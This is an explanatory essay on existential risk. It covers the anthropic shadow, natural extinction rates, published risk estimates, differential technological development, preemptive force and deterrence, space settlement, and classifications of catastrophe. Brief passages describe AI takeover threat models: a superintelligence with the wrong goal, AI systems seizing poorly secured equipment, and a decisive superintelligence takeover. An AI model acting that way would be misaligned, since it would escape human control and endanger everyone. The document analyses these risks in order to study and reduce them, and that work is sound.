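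In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that people systematically underestimate such dangers because the worst events leave no one to record them. In their example, an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period and kills everyone nine times out of ten. Of 1,000 planets, 500 have no eruption and 50 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true rate is 5.5 times the observed rate.

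Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors know how many eruptions their planet has had, but they also know that life there has lasted a long time, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common. Suppose a planet has had k eruptions in n periods and life has survived them all. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of this record is

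C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The last factor is the chance that none of the eruptions was fatal. It does not contain p, so it cannot favour one value of p over another. The best estimate of p is k/n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She can obviously treat a long safe record as evidence of low risk. Humans know the same facts about the Earth, so he thinks they should draw the same conclusion.

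If Thomas is right, the 80 years of survival are evidence for the lower risk. A given civilization had a 92 percent chance of lasting that long at the lower risk and a 0.02 percent chance at the higher one, so its survival favours the lower risk by about 4,200 to 1. This assumes the evidence is that this particular planet survived, rather than that somebody somewhere did, which was nearly certain at either risk. Thomas's assumption seems right, because people know which planet they live on. But he acknowledges that it depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, and the doomsday argument depends on a related question.

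Correcting for the bias can make little practical difference. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided the bias by using the date when the Earth formed to estimate how often cosmic catastrophes destroy planets. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the average interval is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas obtains 4.5 billion years without any correction.

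Humanity could go 80 years without an existential disaster even if the risk were high. Bostrom's 25 percent risk over a century works out to 0.29 percent a year, which would give humanity a 79 percent chance of surviving the first 80 years.

### Whether natural hazards matter least

Bostrom thought the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries come from advanced civilization. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but have no such record with their own inventions. He worried that a selection effect might weaken this argument, so he relied mainly on evidence about the hazards themselves. His example was asteroids at least 1 km across, which strike about once every 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. He estimated that most of these asteroids would be too small to kill everyone.

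Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collected estimates for several natural hazards, including some that Bostrom had left off his list:

| Hazard | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano, over 1,000 km³ of material | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Asteroid, 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid, 5 km or more | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
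| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances of the events, not of extinction. The supervolcano figure is the least certain, since an older estimate put the interval between eruptions at 1.1 million years. On the newer figure, supervolcanic eruptions are about 30 times as frequent as impacts by the smaller asteroids, yet Bostrom listed asteroids and excluded supervolcanoes. Whether people can survive an event also matters, and people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

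Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also estimated the total natural extinction risk, including hazards nobody has discovered. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They concluded that the true yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, which would give the species only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, which would give it a chance of about one in a million. Using the two million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, they lowered the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

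They also tested whether a selection effect biased these limits, since a species might need to survive for a very long time before it could develop science and measure its own age. This barely mattered in most of their models, because if extinction were common, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would see that their history was short. The bias became severe only if science almost always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. They thought this implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

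At 1 in 87,000 a year, the natural risk is about 0.11 percent per century. If Bostrom's 25 percent covers one century, it is more than 200 times as large, which fits his claim that natural hazards contribute very little. But the limit does not cover dangers that modern life has increased. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that travel could spread a natural disease much further than in the past. Bostrom did not list natural disease as an exception to his rule that the main risks come from human activity, presumably for the same reason.

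The limit also applies only to extinction. Early humans survived supervolcanoes, but they had no industrial civilization to lose, so their survival is no evidence of whether people today would rebuild one after a large eruption. A permanent failure to rebuild would be a crunch. Natural hazards may therefore matter more to existential risk than to extinction risk, though probably still much less than the dangers people create.

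### Later estimates

In 2006 Bostrom compared his figure with Leslie's 30 percent and with the British astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that present civilization had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. An informal poll that Sandberg and Bostrom held at an Oxford conference two years later produced a median estimate of 19 percent for the probability of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6.

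Larger surveys have since produced lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The two groups still disagreed after exchanging arguments for months. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the danger from AI alone.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
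|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilization | By 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford poll, 2008 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century | About 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% (median) |
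| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Not stated | 5% (median) |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Bostrom's figure includes lasting tyranny and stagnation, which the tournament's extinction question left out. Ord gave humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, so his estimate of the risk over all time is about three times his estimate for one century.

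These differences do not fully explain the gap between the superforecasters' estimate and Bostrom's. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, so extinction presumably made up a good part of his 25 percent. If the annual risk stayed constant, the experts' 6 percent would grow to 25 percent in about 360 years, and the superforecasters' 1 percent in about 2,200.

The superforecasters' track record is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but that record comes from questions that resolve within a few years. They also did badly on AI. In 2022 they gave about a 2 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

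## Recommended responses: the order of technologies, preemptive force and space settlement

Bostrom thought even a 1 percent risk would justify serious effort, so his recommendations do not depend on a precise estimate. He called first for more research and public debate, complaining that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. He wanted international institutions to share the cost of protection fairly, because a ban that most countries enforced might achieve little if a few careless ones carried on. He also suggested inexpensive direct measures, such as government funding for more asteroid searches, disease monitoring, antidote stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals. A public watchdog could order independent reviews of risky physics experiments, instead of relying on researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. He wrote that a million dollars would make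 a vast difference to research on existential risk but hardly any to world peace.

Bostrom's two more contentious proposals were that people should influence the order in which technologies arrive and that, in an extreme case, states should be ready to attack a country that refused to control a technology capable of killing everyone. He did not recommend settling space, although several well-known scientists recommended it at about the same time.

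### Why the order of inventions matters

Bostrom doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be completely effective, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large factories. How much this matters depends on the danger. A ban on ozone-depleting chemicals can succeed even if some companies cheat, because the damage depends on the total amount released. But a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. If 100 laboratories could make them, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in any given year despite the ban, the chance that none had done so after ten years would be about 1 in 23,000.

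In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg looked at past attempts to restrict technologies and found that none had worked completely. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry wanted it to, and the American government failed to stop advanced encryption from spreading in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. Restrictions have worked better on nuclear weapons, which need large and visible facilities, and on human cloning, which few people want. A 1995 treaty banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle.

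In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) objects that Bostrom was too dismissive of partial solutions. People benefit from locking their doors, for example, even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also thinks that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. This is a good argument for including bans in Bostrom's own plan, because an imperfect ban may still delay a technology long enough for people to prepare a defence.

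Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He named and defined the idea in 2002, though Sandberg credits it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can reduce risk even if people eventually invent everything they can. Suppose engineers would normally invent a weapon in 10 years and a defence against it in 25, leaving 15 years without protection. At a 2 percent risk of catastrophe per year, the total risk over that gap would be about 26 percent. Delaying the weapon by five years and speeding up the defence by eight would shorten the gap to two years and reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

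For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build weapons, because a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. For biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom considered a technology neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally. But he made an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible", which he thought useful because it would increase their lead over potential enemies. That exception could undermine the whole policy, because nearly every government considers itself responsible and could use the same reasoning to justify joining the arms race he feared.

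### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that if it came early it could help with other risks. It could advise governments and speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, which might matter if uploading was the better route to superintelligence.

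This argument assumes that superintelligence will be about as dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 10 percent, and the risk from nanotechnology is 10 percent without a superintelligence to help and 2 percent with one. The total risk is then about 12 percent if superintelligence comes first and 19 percent if nanotechnology does. But if researchers could use the extra time before superintelligence arrives to reduce its risk to 2 percent, the total would be about 12 percent in either order. If they could reduce it further, delaying superintelligence would be safer, so the need to face a danger eventually is a weak reason to face it soon.

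Nielsen also questions the claim about nanotechnology, because a superintelligence might do more to help people build weapons than to help them build defences. He suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He thinks opinions may have changed partly because public worry has shifted since 2002 from nanotechnology towards AI. Still, he finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop other protective technologies. Sandberg thinks the clearest way to apply Bostrom's principle to AI is to advance AI safety faster than AI capabilities.

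Bostrom also wanted surveillance developed vigorously, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to regulate. He acknowledged that dictators could use it too, and recommended that citizens be able to monitor the surveillance agencies. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

### Later versions of the idea

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned Bostrom's idea into a more general approach for governments and research funders. They describe three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another. Safety technologies modify the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects without changing it. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less danger. Sandbrink et al. (2024) renamed the approach in the journal version,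 *Risk-sensitive innovation*, but kept its two main requirements, that people can foresee a technology's effects and can speed up or delay its arrival.

Solar power meets both requirements. Governments and companies kept investing in it while it was still expensive, partly because they wanted a substitute for fossil fuels. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments have doubled. After ten doublings, a module would cost about a ninth as much. Quantum-resistant encryption is another example, because cryptographers began designing it before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the older methods.

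Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed a more political version in his essay "My techno-optimism", published in late November 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He calls it d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices can soon detect the new virus. If a device detects it, people put on masks, and anyone who tests positive stays at home. Only about 60 percent of people follow this advice, but that is enough to end the outbreak in two months.

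Buterin agrees with Bostrom about building defences first but not about surveillance. He thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves, and wants defences that don't depend on good people being in charge. His approach has attracted some investment. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found start-ups, has launched a programme for defensive technology.

Buterin found one criticism of his essay especially compelling, which was that if superintelligence could arrive in about six years, people may not have time to build the defences and will also have to slow AI down. He would begin by making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, including the owners of any poorly secured equipment that an AI system takes over. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause", in which governments cut the world's available computing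 power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way to enforce the pause would be to build AI hardware that shuts down unless three international bodies approve its use every week. The approval would cover all such machines or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 also wanted governments to be able to slow AI development. A slowdown helps most if protective work continues. If developers stopped all AI research for a year, safer methods and more dangerous systems would both arrive a year later, although people could still use the time to improve other defences.

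### Prediction and dual use

Changing the order in which technologies are developed helps only if people know which ones are dangerous, and this can be hard to predict. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

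Sandberg thinks a technology's danger is easier to predict when it follows from the technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell in advance that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually and people can study weaker versions.

Even a correct prediction may not settle whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen cites the missile shield President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have protected Americans from attack, but it might also have made an American first strike more tempting, because fewer Soviet missiles could get through in retaliation. A country could also use a vaccine offensively by keeping it from an enemy during an epidemic. Nielsen still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, but he wants independent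 people with different views to keep reassessing such judgements.

One advantage of speeding up defences over slowing down weapons is that a single funder may be enough, whereas delaying a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to cooperate. If ten funders each independently have a 20 percent chance of supporting a useful defence, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. If ten laboratories each have the same chance of wrongly deciding to build a dangerous device, it is equally likely that at least one will build it.

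### Bostrom's case for preemptive force

Bostrom imagined a leading laboratory that has just built an advanced assembler. Experts can already tell that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable defence. Designs for the replicators may be available on the internet, and the open literature contains most of the research that other laboratories need to build their own assemblers. Unless somebody intervenes, the technology will soon reach hostile governments, hate groups and perhaps individuals, and one of them will eventually destroy the biosphere.

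Bostrom wanted countries to agree to limit how people used assemblers, and to monitor them thoroughly, until defences were ready. If a country refused, the others should first try to persuade it. They should then threaten force and, if necessary, use it, on these conditions:

1. All efforts at persuasion have failed.
2. Without action, an existential catastrophe is highly probable.
3. The attackers use enough force to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, but no more than they need.

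Bostrom added that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions.

Bostrom argued that a country that developed such technology without adequate controls would be committing aggression, even if it had attacked nobody. He thought this would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wanted people to discuss the morality of such cases in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has been demonstrated, and here the first demonstration might kill everyone.

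If one accepts every detail of the story, it is hard to say that the other countries should do nothing. Respecting the border would not save the people living behind it, since the replicators would kill them too. But real governments would not know that all the details were true.

### Mistakes, abuse and the incentive to strike first

Governments can be wrong about a threat. In March 2003, a year after Bostrom's article appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A threat from nanotechnology might be even harder to judge, because inspectors would have no large factories to look for.

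Fairly accurate intelligence could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 suspicious research programmes were dangerous, analysts who identified 95 percent of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones would flag 95 dangerous programmes and 495 harmless ones. About 84 percent of their warnings would be false. Bostrom's requirement that catastrophe be highly probable would rule out an attack based on one such warning alone, but frightened leaders might not apply it strictly.

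Powerful states could also abuse the policy. Bostrom said that a powerful nation or a coalition might have to act for its own and the common interest, but he did not say who should decide when these interests coincide. If the country with the first assembler stopped everyone else from building one, it could use its monopoly to dominate the world and perhaps establish the permanent tyranny that he feared elsewhere in the paper. Independent inspectors and published evidence would make abuse less likely, and the attackers could accept the same limits and inspections that they imposed on others.

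The policy would be hardest to apply to the countries most able to develop dangerous technology. An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Even if the refusing country had no nuclear weapons, the attack might convince other countries that they needed them. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor had led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined nuclear weapons programme.

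A country that expects an attack also has reason to hide its research, hurry to finish it or strike first. Bostrom worried about this kind of crisis instability with nanotechnology, and announcing a policy of preemption could make it worse. An attack also might not stop the technology. A ban is hard to enforce when people can copy the designs from the internet and build the device in a small laboratory, and attackers may never find every copy for the same reasons.

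Force could still be justified if it delayed the technology until defences were ready. An attack that caused a two-year delay might save everyone if defences were a year away, but if they were thirty years away, the coalition might have to keep attacking or occupy the country. Bostrom's scenario includes a plan to build defences, but he did not say how long they would take.

### From a single strike to permanent policing

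Bostrom returned to the problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Its central claim, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

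Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with "easy nukes". If people had discovered a simple way to make nuclear weapons in the 1930s or 1940s, governments could not have relied on controlling rare materials or large factories. Nielsen argues that humanity's survival does not rule out such methods, because materials combine in nature more or less at random, whereas a scientist who understands the physics can search directly for a dangerous combination.

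In 2002 Bostrom proposed force against a single country as a last resort. In the 2019 paper he considers preventive policing of everyone, together with effective global governance. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to analyse. This might catch an attacker without a war, but it would also give a bad government the means to stay in power. Buterin cites the scenario as an example of the extreme centralized control he wants to avoid.

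Bostrom did not recommend fitting everyone with such a device now. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that he called mass surveillance necessary only in certain cases, such as a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. Bostrom thought surveillance and global governance would protect people from many dangers, but that the strength of the case for them depended on how likely the hypothesis was. He also discussed the disadvantages of both.

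In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a strategy closer to preemption. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this prospect would deter states from trying. They named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might start with spying and covert hacking, then attack the power supply of data centres, and finally bomb the buildings.

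Each state in this strategy only has to fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack, and to believe that its rivals would do the same. The states do not need to agree on what is good for humanity, as Bostrom's coalition does. The strategy is therefore more realistic in a divided world, but it also gives states a reason to sabotage a safe project that might make a rival too powerful.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, replied that the strategy differs from nuclear deterrence because states may not be able to see how far a rival has progressed or agree on what progress would justify an attack, and sabotage may not work reliably. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can also wait until it is sure, whereas one that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the system is finished, so any doubt about the date is a reason to attack early. Clear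 agreements on inspection could reduce that pressure, but states able to negotiate them might also be able to agree on a slowdown.

### Space settlement as a backup

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom presents space colonization mainly as a hazard, because it might start a race for unclaimed space. He does not include settling other planets among his recommendations.

Others at the time did recommend space settlement. Leslie thought that space colonies would make humanity much harder to wipe out, and that sealed artificial habitats on Earth could offer some protection sooner. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in a 1993 article in *Nature* that people alive now probably do not live at a special point in human history. If there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the middle 95 percent of it, a species 200,000 years old should last between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years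 more. Gott wanted people to improve their chances of survival by colonizing space. In October 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking told *The Daily Telegraph* that he did not expect humanity to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space. He was particularly worried that someone would create a deadly virus, by accident or on purpose.

A colony could protect humanity from many of the hazards on Bostrom's list, but only if it could survive without supplies from Earth:

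| Hazard | Would a self-sufficient colony help? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war, asteroid impact or runaway warming | Yes, because the damage would stay on Earth |
| Natural or engineered disease | Usually, though a virus that caused no symptoms for many months could arrive with travellers |
| Self-replicating machines | Yes after an accident on Earth, but less so if an attacker sent them into space |
| Collapse without the resources to rebuild | Yes, if colonists could bring back tools and knowledge |
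| Permanent world dictatorship | Perhaps, if the colony could stay independent |
| Hostile superintelligence | Probably not, because it could follow people into space |
| Change of empty space to a lower-energy state | No, because it could reach Mars in less than half an hour |
| Shutdown of a simulation | No |
| Evolution that removes what people value | No, and a race to settle space could make it more likely |

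The benefit of a space colony therefore depends on which hazards cause most of the risk. If Earth faced a 10 percent risk of extinction in a century, and 6 percentage points of it came from dangers that could also reach a colony, even a perfect colony could only reduce the risk to 6 percent. The benefit would be smaller still if, as Bostrom thought in 2002, superintelligence and nanotechnology were among the main dangers.

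The order of technologies matters here too. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before discovering radioactivity. They might then have had settlements on other planets by the time anyone could build a nuclear weapon. In reality, nuclear weapons came first, and nobody has yet built a colony that could survive alone. Nielsen recommends working towards one because it would be isolated from some of the dangers on Earth. He thinks settlements will look economically unrealistic for decades but could prosper over a thousand years.

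Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, still listed space colonization races among the possible dangers. For protection, he suggested a refuge on Earth, perhaps deep underground, where a quarantined group would live at all times with supplies for ten years or more and tools for farming when they came out. This would be much easier than settling Mars, and survivors would have breathable air and drinkable water even after a nuclear winter or a large asteroid impact. The refuge would be much less useful if self-replicating machines had consumed the biosphere.

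The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale space settlement would make humanity less safe. Colonies might develop different interests and eventually different kinds of people, and might go to war with Earth or each other. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it, as Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro had pointed out in 1994. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so someone who could steer them would have far more opportunities to cause an impact than to prevent one.

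Deudney's argument is strongest against rival powers that rush to build large colonies and control the routes between them. It is weaker against one small settlement under international control, which would have little reason or ability to attack Earth. But such a settlement would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time, and by the time it no longer needed them, it might be large enough to pose the dangers Deudney describes.

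## How the four classes compare, and the rule that treats them alike

Bostrom's four classes include disasters as different as a burning atmosphere and a society of joyless workers. But his rule of thumb for moral action, Maxipok, treats them alike because it depends only on the probability of avoiding all of them.

### The seven cases side by side

An existential disaster is permanent by definition, so none of the seven cases can be reversed once complete. They differ in how long people could still stop the disaster after it began.

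| Case | Speed | Who is left | Human cause | Chance to turn back | Depends on a theory of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Almost immediate | Nobody | Yes | None | Hardly |
| Self-replicating machines or an engineered virus | Days to years | Nobody | Yes | Some, if people detect it early | Hardly |
| Shutdown of a simulation | Immediate | Nobody inside it | Perhaps | None | Hardly |
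| Superintelligence with the wrong goal | Probably fast | Perhaps only the machine | Yes | Only before it gains enough power | Somewhat |
| Collapse without recovery, or stagnation | Sudden or gradual | Possibly billions of people | Mostly | Perhaps for centuries | Heavily |
| Rule by one upload or regime | Months to decades | Whoever the ruler allows | Yes | Until the ruler's power is secure | Heavily |
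| Evolution that removes what people value | Centuries or longer | Minds that may not be conscious | Yes, at first | Mainly near the start | Heavily |

Bostrom observed that human activity causes the leading hazard in every class. In a note he made an exception for technological arrest, presumably because people don't cause the failure when a step is too difficult for them.

People would generally find the faster disasters easier to recognise. Almost everyone would call the burning of the atmosphere a disaster, but nobody could stop it once it started. Competition among uploads might leave centuries in which to act, but people could disagree throughout that time about whether anything was wrong. Superintelligence is an exception because it could act quickly and people could still disagree about whether the machine's existence had any value.

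### Gaps and overlaps

Nuclear war and superintelligence can each lead to outcomes in several classes. This would not be a problem if every outcome belonged to exactly one class, but some belong to two and others to none.

If survivors of a nuclear war never rebuilt, and an asteroid killed their descendants 50,000 years later, humanity would have suffered a crunch and then a bang. The simplest solution is to classify the case by the event that first destroyed most of humanity's potential, here the war. The border between shrieks and whimpers is harder to draw. Suppose uploads gave up everything people value within ten years of the first upload. People could call this a whimper or a shriek, depending on whether they thought a posthuman civilization had already existed or had never properly begun.

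A slow extinction before posthumanity fits none of the four classes. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, a population of 8.2 billion would fall below 1,000 after 56 generations, or about 1,700 years. This would be too slow for a bang, which has to be "relatively sudden". A crunch requires human life to continue, and a shriek or a whimper can happen only after some form of posthumanity is reached.

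Bostrom left falling fertility off the list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely, not because it was too slow. He may therefore have meant "relatively sudden" loosely enough to include 1,700 years, which is short compared with a future of a billion years. On that reading, though, a society that collapsed and then took 1,700 years to die out would also have gone extinct suddenly, and there would be almost no difference between a bang and a crunch.

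The four classes leave another gap for disasters that happen after posthumanity is reached. A war that reduced a flourishing posthuman civilization to permanent poverty in a week would be neither a bang, because there would be survivors, nor a whimper, because the loss would be sudden. The machine that kills everyone and keeps running may also fit no class.

### The replacement classes

When Bostrom revised his definition in 2012, he also replaced the four classes. The new ones depend on technological maturity instead of posthumanity:

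1. Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
3. Flawed realization: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
4. Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later events permanently ruin them.

"Humanity" here means intelligent life from Earth, human or not. Most of the earlier cases have an obvious place in the new classification, but several move.

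| Outcome | Class in 2002 | Later class |
|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere, replicators or a virus kill everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
| Falling fertility slowly ends humanity | None | Human extinction |
| The simulation stops | Bang | Human extinction, or subsequent ruination if it happens after maturity |
| Superintelligence kills everyone, keeps running and reaches maturity | Shriek or none | Flawed realization |
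| Collapse without recovery | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| A regime allows some posthumanity but halts technology early | Shriek | Permanent stagnation |
| A regime or upload reaches maturity and wastes it | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| Evolution removes what people value after maturity | Whimper | Usually flawed realization |
| Aliens destroy a mature civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination |

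The evolutionary whimper moves to flawed realization because Bostrom came to see it as the result of a bad starting point. A civilization that reaches maturity while split into competing factions may be bound to decline, however good its first years are. He called this ephemeral realization. He thought people today did not need to work on subsequent ruination directly, since all they can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

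The new scheme closes the main gaps. Extinction no longer has to be sudden, a posthuman civilization can fall quickly or slowly, and there is a class for a machine that outlives its makers. But the name "human extinction" is now misleading, because an outcome in which a machine kills every human could belong under flawed realization.

The new classes also overlap. A civilization that stagnated until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would fit two of them, since it would have survived without reaching maturity and then died out without reaching it. Technological maturity is a very high standard, so a society of happy posthumans who stopped at half the achievable level of technology would fit the description of permanent stagnation, yet they might have lost too little to meet Bostrom's own definition of an existential catastrophe.

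### Decisive and accumulative risks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, classifies AI risks by how the disaster develops rather than by its outcome. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that destroys humanity or its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

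A decisive disaster starts from a single superintelligence that can reach every part of society and gains power without effective resistance. An accumulative disaster starts from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting particular parts of society. Their effects spread from there, and these smaller disruptions gradually reduce society's ability to repair itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot restore order because nobody trusts official information. Countries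 are too preoccupied with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

An invented calculation shows why the connections matter. If five systems each had a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. If instead the first had a 10 percent chance of failing, and each failure gave the next a 50 percent chance, all five would fail once in 160 cases. Someone who assessed each system separately would miss nearly all of this risk.

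The story's weak point is its claim that society could never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections explain how a collapse could become global, but the world's economies recovered from COVID-19. A worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected countries to help, which makes recovery harder, though Rodriguez's research on rebuilding suggests it would still be possible.

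Kasirzadeh's division cuts across Bostrom's classes, since either kind of risk could end in a bang or a crunch. She presents Bostrom as a leading source of the decisive view. That fits his superintelligence examples, but his crunches and whimpers already included slow failures. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it does not fit her definition exactly because it needs no final shock or collapse.

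Her distinction is most useful for deciding what to do. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation rules. For accumulative risks, she recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole banking system. Critics may say that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. She answers that this complexity is realistic and that monitoring could reveal early warning signs, but she leaves the critical thresholds for later research. Until researchers identify those thresholds, regulators would not know which signs to act on.

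### Maxipok and maximin

Maxipok is the rule of maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom offered it for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He called it "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have other moral goals too. He hoped it would direct effort away from projects that mainly make donors feel good. Work on existential risks brings little of that satisfaction because the risks cause almost no suffering until disaster strikes, and he suggested giving more social credit to people who do it.

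Bostrom contrasted Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate existential risk entirely. A change of empty space to a lower-energy state that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, so under maximin they should choose whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen. Suppose a party is worth 2 if the world ends tomorrow and 50 if it does not, while useful work is worth 1 if the world ends and 100 if it does not. The party is the better choice under maximin even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion. Bostrom admitted that partying was attractive but thought it better to allow for the possibility that humanity survives.

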